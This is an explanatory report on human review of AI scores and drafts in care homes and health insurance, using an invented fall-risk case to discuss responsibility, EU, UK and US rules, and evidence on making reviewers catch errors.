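"Responsible" can mean at least four things here. Someone should explain to the daughter why nobody checked on her mother at night. Someone should correct the care plan and any other residents' scores with the same problem. Someone may have to compensate Mrs Hall for the injury. And a professional body or regulator may sanction whoever fell below the required standard, for example by restricting a nurse's right to practise or fining the home.

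These duties can fall on different people. The nurse can explain why she typed "none" and can rewrite Mrs Hall's plan, but she doesn't know how the model weighed her answer and can't repair the model. In England and most American states, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, so the home's insurer would probably pay any compensation. The nurse would still have to answer for her own conduct if her professional body investigated.

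### What each party knew and controlled

In this invented case, a small company owns the home, and the local council pays for Mrs Hall's place. The council's contract requires a fall-risk score within four hours of every admission. The software's form has a field for the number of past falls but no option for "not known".

| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Mrs Hall has dementia, and nobody had confirmed her answer | The answer, the approval, and whether to phone the daughter later |
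| Care provider | One nurse covers both admissions and the medicine round, and nurses approve most scores within seconds | Staffing, training, the choice of software and any audit of low scores |
| Software supplier | Few residents in the training data had dementia | The form, the model and the warnings on the screen |
| Council | What it pays and what its contract requires | The fee and the four-hour deadline |

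The nurse made an avoidable mistake. She knew that a woman with dementia had answered the question, and the daughter was only in the car park. A fair disciplinary panel would ask what a competent nurse would have done with the medicine round due and nobody to take it over. It might decide that the nurse should have phoned the daughter that evening. It would have less reason to blame her for trusting the 9%, because nobody had told her about the training data.

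The provider gave one nurse two jobs at once, and its own records showed that she and her colleagues were approving scores too quickly to be checking them. In England, the CQC can prosecute a provider whose failure to give safe care causes avoidable harm. The provider might reply that it had no means of examining the model, which is plausible for a small company. AHCA/NCAL told the US government that most long-term care providers lack the staff and money for the complex purchasing processes that large health systems use.

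The supplier had information that nobody in the home had. AHCA/NCAL lists fall-risk assessment among the uses of AI that directly affect patients' safety, and it wants the government to hold vendors accountable for bias in such tools. Its members have an interest in saying this, because they would otherwise bear more of the cost. But the supplier is the only party that can fix the form or the model for every customer. Its contract may still require clinicians to check each score, which lets the supplier blame the nurse when something goes wrong.

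A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim against its maker without proving negligence. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date.

The council never saw the score, and it would be very hard to show that its fee caused a particular fall, but the fee still affects how many nurses a home can afford. According to official figures that AHCA/NCAL cites, American skilled nursing facilities had an overall profit margin of 0.4% in 2023 and lost money the year before. A home with margins like these can't easily add a second nurse on Friday afternoons.

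The nurse was closest to the fall, but she can do the least to prevent the next one. If 200 homes use the software and each admits three people with dementia a month, the form collects 600 such histories a month, of which this nurse might take two. Retraining or dismissing her would leave the other 598 unchanged, while adding a "not known" option to the form would improve all 600.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

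Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it mainly on human error.

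Another is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic brakes. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators asked whether the driver had been watching videos on her phone. After Elish's article appeared, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. As with Mrs Hall's nurse, a person can be partly at fault and still take more than her share of the blame.

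Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to take the blame right after a well-publicised accident.

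The first account of a fall in a care home is often an incident form, which the manager who set the rota may complete the same night. If the form has a box for staff error but none for software, the investigation starts with the nurse.

Elish chose a few famous accidents, which show that blame can work this way but not how often it does. She also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. The law may divide liability for Mrs Hall's hip injury more fairly than the nurse's colleagues assign blame, but a nurse under investigation can lose her job long before anyone looks at the training data.

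### Does having a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) studied 41 policies, including 23 laws and bills, that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and move responsibility from the officials who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

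Officials can praise an algorithm as better than people and, when someone criticises it, point to the person who checks it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but also called it a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Australia's health department similarly attributed wrong funding levels to what assessors had entered.

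Green finds the same problem in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and then it has to be good enough to justify that influence. The same applies to a fall-risk score's influence on care, even if the care home tells families the score is "only advisory."

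He would instead put the burden on the organisation before it starts using the system. A government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. Australia's health department would have found this difficult in 2025, because nobody had trialled the final version of its funding algorithm.

Green's view of reviewers may be too pessimistic for some care work. The experiments on detection mostly support him when reviewers have only the information on a screen, but the child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, who had other information, resisted many faulty scores. His proposal is also designed for governments. A home with 40 beds can't run a public review of every program it buys, so a regulator or a large purchaser would have to test each program once for many homes.

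### Why keep a named person?

If no named person is responsible for a score, the family has nobody to contact about it. A named nurse can hear from the family about a recent fall and change the care plan the same day, but only if she has the authority to do so. Australia's assessment delegates gave families someone to complain to but could not alter the funding level.

Professionals also have duties that software cannot hold, and unlike software, they can lose their licence or be questioned by a coroner. A nurse has to assess the patient in front of her and speak up about unsafe staffing, whatever the software recommends. This responsibility makes it easier for her to refuse if a manager asks her to approve 60 scores in two hours, because the manager has to take the risk to her registration seriously.

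Some legislators want to reduce that responsibility. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) describes a California bill, AB 2575, that would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. It had not become law when she wrote in August. Such a law could protect a nurse who followed a misleading prediction she could not check. But if the employer has to pay only when its nurse was negligent, a badly worded law could leave the injured resident with nobody to claim compensation from, so the law would need to establish who pays instead.

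More than one party can answer for the same decision. The nurse can answer for not asking the daughter, the provider for giving the nurse no time to ask, and the supplier for a model that worked poorly for people with dementia.

### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act divides human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The Act calls the developer the "provider", which is confusing in care, where that word usually means the organisation that delivers the care. It calls the care home or council that uses the system the "deployer".

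The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the developer's main duty. The developer must supply the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override a result, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. If Mrs Hall's score came under this article, the developer would have had to make clear the system's weakness with dementia. The article does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors.

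The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, which here is the care home. The home must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If the home has reason to think that normal use of the system is creating a serious risk, it must suspend that use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, although a family might not bring a claim until much later.

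Neither article mentions time for checking, though "necessary support" could include it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July amendments did not change that phrase. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A home could therefore argue that it is free to set its own rota, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether two minutes per score counts as necessary support.

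The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Until the duties apply, no authority can fine a care home for breaching Article 26.

### Which care decisions count as high-risk?

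Annex III lists most of the Act's high-risk uses. It covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential public services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services (Statewatch, *Annex I*). These include social services for people who need protection because of dependency or old age (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 58*).

A developer can no longer keep a system off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer, which answers part of Green's complaint. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement does not change. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page described them as a draft open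 for comment until 23 July.

The first four rows below are based on examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. The last row follows from the Act's separate rule for products, described in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets limited home-care hours first | Yes |
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about one person's care benefits | Yes |
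| Summarising a conversation for an eligibility decision, when the case handler was present and can check the summary | No, exempt |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | Not under the health insurance category |
| Scoring a care-home resident's risk of falling | Only if it is, for example, a medical device that needs an outside assessment |

Under the third row, the tool that left out Mr Rahman's swallowing problem would seem to be exempt in an EU country, because his social worker was in the room when he coughed and could check the summary afterwards. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would then apply to it. This is worrying because the exemption assumes that a person who was present can find what is missing, and omissions are the errors she is least likely to notice. If the summary went straight into a program that scored his needs, the Commission would treat the tool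 and the program as one system, and the exemption might not hold.

The fourth row matters for predictions like the one in the Lokken case. The health insurance category covers setting premiums and assessing risk, so a private insurer could use a similar model to end a nursing stay without falling under that category. An insurer running a public scheme for a government might still fall under the rules on public services.

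The Act may not cover fixed scoring rules at all, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points system that sets someone's home-care budget could therefore be subject to fewer duties than a chatbot that answers questions about that budget. Data protection law does not make this distinction.

### When is a decision solely automated?

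Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data, as most care decisions do. The right would be easy to avoid if one click by an official were enough to make a decision count as human.

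The EU's Court of Justice limited that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because the bank had made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated it.

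Mrs Hall's daughter is in much the same position between the nurse and the supplier. By the court's reasoning, a company that sells care-needs scores might be making decisions itself if councils nearly always follow its scores, and it would then owe people an explanation. A fall-risk score is a harder case, because a court would first have to accept that its effects are serious enough. In both cases, the test is how much the score influences the outcome in practice, so a person's signature isn't enough to show that the person made the decision.

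In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations now have more freedom to automate serious decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a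 human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data.

In guidance written under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that meaningful review requires reviewers with the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must also weigh the recommendation against the other evidence and not apply it routinely. Green points out that both the ICO and European regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

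How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor test of the review by itself, because a reviewer who disagrees can be changing a correct result to a wrong one. Regulators would learn more by asking what the reviewer looked at and for how long.

The EDPS sets a higher standard. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and effective oversight as involvement that changes outcomes for the better, for example by preventing harm. A nurse with all the necessary qualifications and powers would still fall short if she introduced more errors into the scores than she corrected. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so an organisation could fail to meet these definitions without breaking any rule.

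### Coverage decisions in the United States

American rules for insurers focus on who decides and what evidence they use. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

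In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare clarified that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but can't end her stay because of the prediction alone and must first reassess her condition. If the software predicts that Mrs Doyle will be discharged on day 17, someone still has to check whether she can climb her stairs before the plan ends her stay.

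The disputed stays in the Lokken case date from before the rule, so that lawsuit may never test it. The Inspector General's figures on reversed nursing-facility denials come from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. They suggest that telling reviewers which evidence to use was not enough to prevent many questionable denials, though they don't prove that insurers broke the rule.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit about software. An insurer's AI tool must use the patient's own clinical information and can't rely only on data about groups. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may refuse, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. State regulators can inspect the tool. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, so SB 1120 would probably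 not help Mrs Doyle even if she lived in California.

Other states are choosing very different wording. Khan reports that Washington passed a law this year requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, while a 2025 Texas law bans the use of algorithms to deny benefits. Some weaker bills would let a business stop disclosing that AI produced a healthcare document once a person has reviewed it. Even if the reviewer only glanced at the document, the patient would lose a notice that gives them a reason to look more closely.

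Khan also describes an early draft of a California bill on critical infrastructure, which would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept a model's recommendations. No insurer's reviewers appear to have this protection yet. A similar ban for insurance would cover the alleged target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction.

### The rules set deadlines but no minimum time

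All of these rules require more than a person's presence, at least once regulators' guidance is included. They differ mainly in how much of that requirement is in the law itself.

| Rule | Competence | Authority to disagree | Records | Minimum time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Required | Automatic logs for six months | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance | In guidance | General duty to show compliance | None |
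| UK law since February 2026 | In guidance | In guidance | General duty to show compliance | None |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Required | Implied | Written reasons for a denial | None |
| California's SB 1120 | Required | Implied | Written reasons, and a tool open to inspection | None |

Where the American rules mention time, they set a maximum. A Medicare Advantage plan, for instance, now has seven days to answer an ordinary request for prior authorization and 72 hours for an urgent one. Patients need those deadlines, but an insurer can meet them more cheaply by giving reviewers less time per case than by hiring more reviewers.

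Regulators could require each organisation to record how many outputs it expects a reviewer to check in a shift, how long a proper check takes and which manager approved the workload. A fixed minimum time per check would be clumsy, since a routine approval may need one minute and a disputed denial may need an hour. The nurse with 60 outputs needed six minutes for each, or six hours in total, but had only two hours, so the manager would have had to sign a plan that was four hours short.

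## Which changes to the work make review catch more errors?

A manager whose review plan is four hours short may not be able to hire anyone, but she can change how the nurse uses the two hours available. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from studies of physicians, radiologists and people doing online tasks. A care home can use it to decide what to try, but would still have to measure whether the change works there.

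### Judging before seeing the output

A nurse who sees the software's score of 9% before she has thought about Mrs Hall will probably start from 9% and adjust too little. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models this pull towards advice already seen as an "anchor weight". The nurse can avoid it by recording her own estimate before the software shows its score, then looking again if the two differ.

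Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper mainly about manipulative chatbots, reports that these designs reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task resembles fall-risk scoring more than most do, since both involve a prediction about a person that nobody can verify at the time.

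In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw the opinion of a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answer. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Answering first added 57 seconds to cases that took over ten minutes, but this difference could also be due to chance.

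The AI scored close to 90% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice. It provides little evidence on whether answering first helps when the advice is wrong. The order also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI's analysis seemed to draw on them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A care home should therefore have the software calculate its score before it receives the nurse's.

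If the nurse is doing a full check anyway, writing down an estimate might take 20 seconds. Over 20 checks, that adds up to about the time of one check. The bigger risk is that she resents it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A nurse who feels this way can type 10% for everyone instead of making real estimates.

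Recording an estimate first would not have helped Mrs Hall if the nurse had based it on the form. The nurse had just typed "none" under past falls, so her estimate would have been low too. The software could instead ask for an observation, such as whether the resident can get out of a chair without using her hands. That gives the nurse evidence the model did not have, but it takes longer than typing a number.

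### Putting the evidence next to each claim

Some drafting tools could let a social worker click on a sentence and see the part of the transcript it came from. This makes an invented statement easy to catch, because no part of the transcript supports it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link to the relevant ten seconds of a one-hour recording meets that condition, but a paragraph about how the model weighs its inputs usually doesn't.

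A link to a source can also reassure people who never click it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which clickable sources influenced how much people trusted AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but has not necessarily helped them tell good advice from bad.

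The format of an AI's advice can also affect how well reviewers catch its errors. The trade report *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Linking each sentence in the draft to its source does not help reviewers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. The tool would also need to list the remarks about health or daily life that the draft had not used. Mr Rahman's daughter's comment that his tea "goes down the wrong way" would then have appeared on a short list for the social worker to read. But if a model chooses what goes on the list, it can leave the remark out there too.

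When a nurse reviews a score, the most useful evidence may be the source of each answer behind it. A nurse who reads "No falls in the past year (resident's own answer, dementia, no relative asked)" knows to phone a relative, whereas the answer alone would look reliable. Recording each source would take staff only a few seconds, but they would have to do it on every form.

### Choosing which outputs get a full check

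The nurse can fully check 20 of her 60 outputs, so somebody has to choose which 20. *When is using AI the rational choice?* describes one pattern in which the reviewer accepts the AI's answer when it is confident and otherwise works out the case independently before looking at its advice.

Suppose a reviewer receives 600 outputs over ten shifts, 30 of them wrong, and has time to check 200 fully. The software marks 150 outputs as uncertain, and these include 18 of the 30 errors. If she checks those 150 and picks the other 50 at random from the confident outputs, she will see about 19 errors, compared with about ten if she picked all 200 at random.

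That still leaves 12 errors among the 450 outputs the software was confident about, and she will see only one or two of them. A confidence score reflects how clearly the data supports an answer, so it can't show that the data is wrong. The model might have been very confident that Mrs Hall was at low risk, because a woman who walks independently and has never fallen usually is. A second model that reads the same form doesn't solve this, and *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns of correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another.

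The 50 random checks are worth keeping even though they find few errors. If the nurse checked the next most uncertain outputs instead, she would probably find a few more, but the home would never learn how often the software is wrong when it is confident. After 100 shifts, she would have done 500 random checks and have a reasonable estimate of that rate.

A manager can also choose cases for review by rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. She might require a full check whenever a resident with dementia is the only source for an answer, when a result would reduce someone's care, or when a score has changed sharply since last month. The first rule would have flagged Mrs Hall's case. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, while keeping the sample representative of different groups. It warns that reviewers who sample decisions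 after they take effect may find the harm too late.

### Limiting the caseload

If a nurse can properly check only 20 of the 60 outputs in a shift, the manager could set 20 as the limit. The difficulty is deciding what to do with the other 40. The home could bring in another reviewer, turn off outputs that nobody needs, or label the rest as unchecked. Without one of these, the limit only moves the work into a backlog.

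An unchecked output also needs a safe default. For a new resident's fall-risk score, the default might be two checks a night until a nurse has reviewed the score. This would have protected Mrs Hall on her first weekend, but it adds work for the night staff. If all 40 unchecked outputs were fall-risk scores and each check took three minutes, the staff would spend four hours a night on them, as long as the nurse needed to finish her reviews.

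EDPS says organisations should give reviewers enough time, and supports this mostly with examples from outside care. In Poland, staff at public job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had excessive workloads, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A care home that limits caseloads but still praises the fastest reviewer will probably also get decisions processed without a proper review. A limit gives staff time for a proper check, but the manager still has to find out whether they use it for that.

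### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because the second finds 60% of the 40% that the first missed. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second adds much less, and nothing if they miss exactly the same ones.

The EDPS describes two ways to arrange a second review. In the first, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the second, both judge the case without seeing each other's answer, so the first judgement can't influence the second. But two nurses who work separately still aren't independent if both start from the same AI output.

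A senior second reviewer may catch more of an AI's errors but can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

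*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how this would have turned out for over 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake news. None of the decisions came from long-term care, and the study didn't test the method with people working this way.

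Overall, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice before their final decision, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who had reached the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice, whereas a fresh tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and tiebreakers were much better at siding with it when it was right.

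So a method can make decisions more accurate on average while catching fewer of the AI's errors. A home that wants the most accurate scores might choose it, but one that introduced review to protect residents from the AI's mistakes might not. The method wouldn't have helped Mrs Hall, because the nurse would have agreed with the model's score, so nobody would have called a tiebreaker.

Having a second person break ties also takes a lot of time. Berger and colleagues found that the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, with a range of 22% to 49% across datasets. At the average rate, the nurse's 60 outputs would need about 20 tiebreaks. At six minutes each, these would take two hours of a second nurse's time, on top of the time the first nurse spends judging all 60. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tiebreaks to the most skilled staff, since pairing anyone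 with a high performer brought the largest gains.

Two reviewers can also wrongly change more correct outputs than one. Suppose either nurse can change a result, and each wrongly changes 1% of correct ones. By the earlier formula, 1,000 outputs with 50 errors would have about 27 errors after both reviews, compared with 29.5 after one. If all errors matter equally, that is a small gain for twice the staff time. If a missed risk does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary change, the second reviewer cuts the total harm by more than half. So a home should probably reserve second reviews for decisions where a missed risk is much worse than an unnecessary change.

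### Planting errors to see who finds them

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a medical AI's responses, and that doctors overseeing the AI usually identified such errors. This is encouraging, but a count of the errors doctors reported leaves out any they all missed. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing in advance which outputs are wrong.

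Some airport baggage scanners use Threat Image Projection, which EDPS describes. The software inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into an X-ray image at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it. This also helps when errors are rare, because someone who may see a planted threat at any moment has a reason to keep looking.

A care home could add a few deliberately false outputs, such as a care plan that contradicts its source note, to the real AI outputs a nurse reviews. The software would keep each planted output out of residents' records and tell the nurse it was planted after she responded. The home should base these outputs on fictional residents or closed cases and avoid planting false alarms at night, since a nurse responding to one isn't available for a real emergency.

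Fully checking one planted output per shift would take a nurse about six minutes. If she caught 12 of 20 over 20 shifts, her detection rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%, which is far too wide for ranking staff. If a team caught 60 of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 70%, which is narrow enough to show whether a change to the screen or the caseload had helped.

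The test measures only the kinds of errors that someone planted. If these are all wrong sums and misspelled names, a high score is little evidence that reviewers catch other kinds. Errors like the one in Mrs Hall's case, where the record is consistent and a reviewer could find the mistake only by seeing the resident, are the hardest to plant. A nurse can't visit a fictional resident, so the home would still need a second nurse to assess real residents independently, which takes far more time.

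Staff may also see planted errors as a trap. They are more likely to accept the practice if managers tell them beforehand that errors are coming and use the results to fix the work. EDPS cites research in which showing operators real failures during training reduced automation bias, so the same collection of errors could also be used to train new nurses.

### What does a clean audit of 300 cases prove?

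An audit rechecks a random sample of finished cases. Suppose an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, each case has a 1 − p chance of being correct, so the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% at an error rate of 1% and smaller at higher rates, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. When an audit finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives a quick estimate of this bound.

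The auditor found no errors in her sample, but that doesn't rule out a 1% error rate, which would mean 200 wrong decisions a year in a council that makes 20,000.

The calculation also assumes that she catches every error in the cases she reviews. If she catches only a share s of them, her chance of finding an error in a given case is p × s, so the bound becomes roughly 1% divided by s.

| Share of errors the auditor catches | Upper bound after 300 cases with no errors found |
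|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 0% | None |

The last row applies to any kind of error that leaves no trace in the file. An auditor who reads 300 fall-risk files without meeting anyone has a detection rate of about zero for falls that nobody recorded, so her clean audit can't show that such falls are rare, even if she is excellent at finding other errors.

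The bound is also an average over everyone in the sample. If only 30 of the 300 residents had dementia, the upper bound for that group is about 10%. An auditor worried about this group should sample more of its members and report their results separately. The bound stops being useful after a software update that changes the scores.

Checking 300 cases takes 30 hours at six minutes per file, or 150 hours if each case needs a half-hour visit. A home with 40 beds can't do this alone, but 30 homes that use the same software could check ten cases each. The pooled result would reflect the software and the homes' average practice, but could fail to reveal a home with unusually poor review.

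### Which records show that nobody is really checking?

Suppose nurses in two care homes each override ten of every 1,000 software outputs. In the first home, the software gets ten outputs wrong. The nurses correct nine of these and change one correct output to a wrong one, leaving two errors. In the second home, the software gets 100 wrong. The nurses again correct nine and introduce one error, leaving 92. The override rate alone does not show this difference.

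An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. That could mean the recommendations were usually right, or that officers had stopped thinking about them. An auditor has to reassess some of the accepted cases to tell which. In the two care homes, rechecking 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs would probably find no errors in the first home and about nine in the second.

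Other records help narrow down where to look:

| Record | Possible sign of nominal review | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Many approvals within seconds | A screen can stay open during the medicine round |
| Overrides by reviewer | One nurse never overrides, though her colleagues do | She may have simpler cases |
| Reasons given | The same phrase for dozens of residents | A detailed reason can still be wrong |
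| Results of re-review | A second assessor finds errors in approved outputs | The second assessor can be wrong too |
| Outcomes for residents | Many falls among people with approved low scores | Extra care after a high score also prevents falls |

Review time is more useful for identifying inadequate checks than for confirming careful ones. Nobody can read a care plan in two seconds, but a nurse who had it open for ten minutes may have been on the phone. If managers turn a minimum time into a target, staff can meet it by waiting before they click.

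Asking for reasons can also backfire. Many systems require a reason for an override but not for an approval, which makes agreeing easier. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation with no real clinicians, even a small penalty for departing from the AI's recommendation pushed decisions towards it. A home could also require a short reason for a random sample of approvals. A reason such as "Watched her walk to the dining room" would show that the nurse had used information that wasn't on the screen.

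### What Dutch care professionals wanted

The Dutch interviews about imaginary dashboards are useful here because the participants, all care professionals, thought about how such a system would fit into their work. Lukkien and colleagues grouped their suggestions into seven prerequisites:

1. Staff and clients should regularly discuss which data the system needs.
2. The system should point out concerns without making the decisions.
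3. It should become more advanced only as people gain experience with it and trust it.
4. It should suit different clients and different levels of staff training.
5. Designers and trainers should counteract bias and a narrow focus on whatever the system highlights.
6. Care staff should help design the system and correct it in use.
7. Looking at its output should become a normal part of the work.

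The sixth comes closest to being a way of catching errors. Participants wanted to set alarm thresholds for individual clients, record why they had or hadn't followed an output, and add things the system had missed. One nurse gave the example of a system that keeps recommending physiotherapy for a client who refuses it.

Participants also described pressure not to disagree. One nurse feared that ignoring a system could "become a difficult story" for a care professional. Others thought staff should be free to depart from its output if they documented their decisions thoroughly, though the documentation would make disagreeing more work. A data specialist described a rule that the responsible practitioner and the manager must discuss every client whom the algorithm flags. The rule would not cover someone like Mrs Hall, whose score is low.

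Several participants wanted systems to offer multiple care strategies so that staff wouldn't fixate on one. This may not work as intended, since the radiologists in Spitzer's study followed more wrong suggestions when the AI gave them a list. That finding may not apply to care strategies, because choosing one is different from making a diagnosis, but a developer should test the idea before relying on it.

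Lukkien and colleagues did not interview clients or family carers, which they list as a limitation, so the study contains only what professionals thought clients needed. One care coordinator said that something a system flags as very problematic may not be a problem for the client. A nurse described an autistic man who often goes to his room because company overstimulates him. She expected a system to flag him as lonely, and a caregiver who didn't know him might agree.

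### What residents and families can check

The man himself could have explained why he goes to his room. Residents and families know about preferences, habits and events that aren't in the record. They also know what happened after the decision, such as whether anyone came at night. They can see that a fact is wrong even though they usually can't judge how a model weighs its data.

The EDPS recommends that organisations collect feedback from the people a system affects, through forms, appeals and anonymous reports, and tell them what changed as a result. A care home could start by sending Mrs Hall's daughter a short message: "We have recorded that your mother has not fallen in the past year, walks on her own and needs no checks at night. Is this right?" She could have corrected the first point in a minute. Asking about specific facts will probably work better than sending her the full plan,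 because she might not notice one wrong sentence among 40.

If sending the message and dealing with the reply takes five minutes on average, that is a little less time than one full check. The message is most worthwhile on admission and after a major change. If the home sent one every week, families would soon stop reading them.

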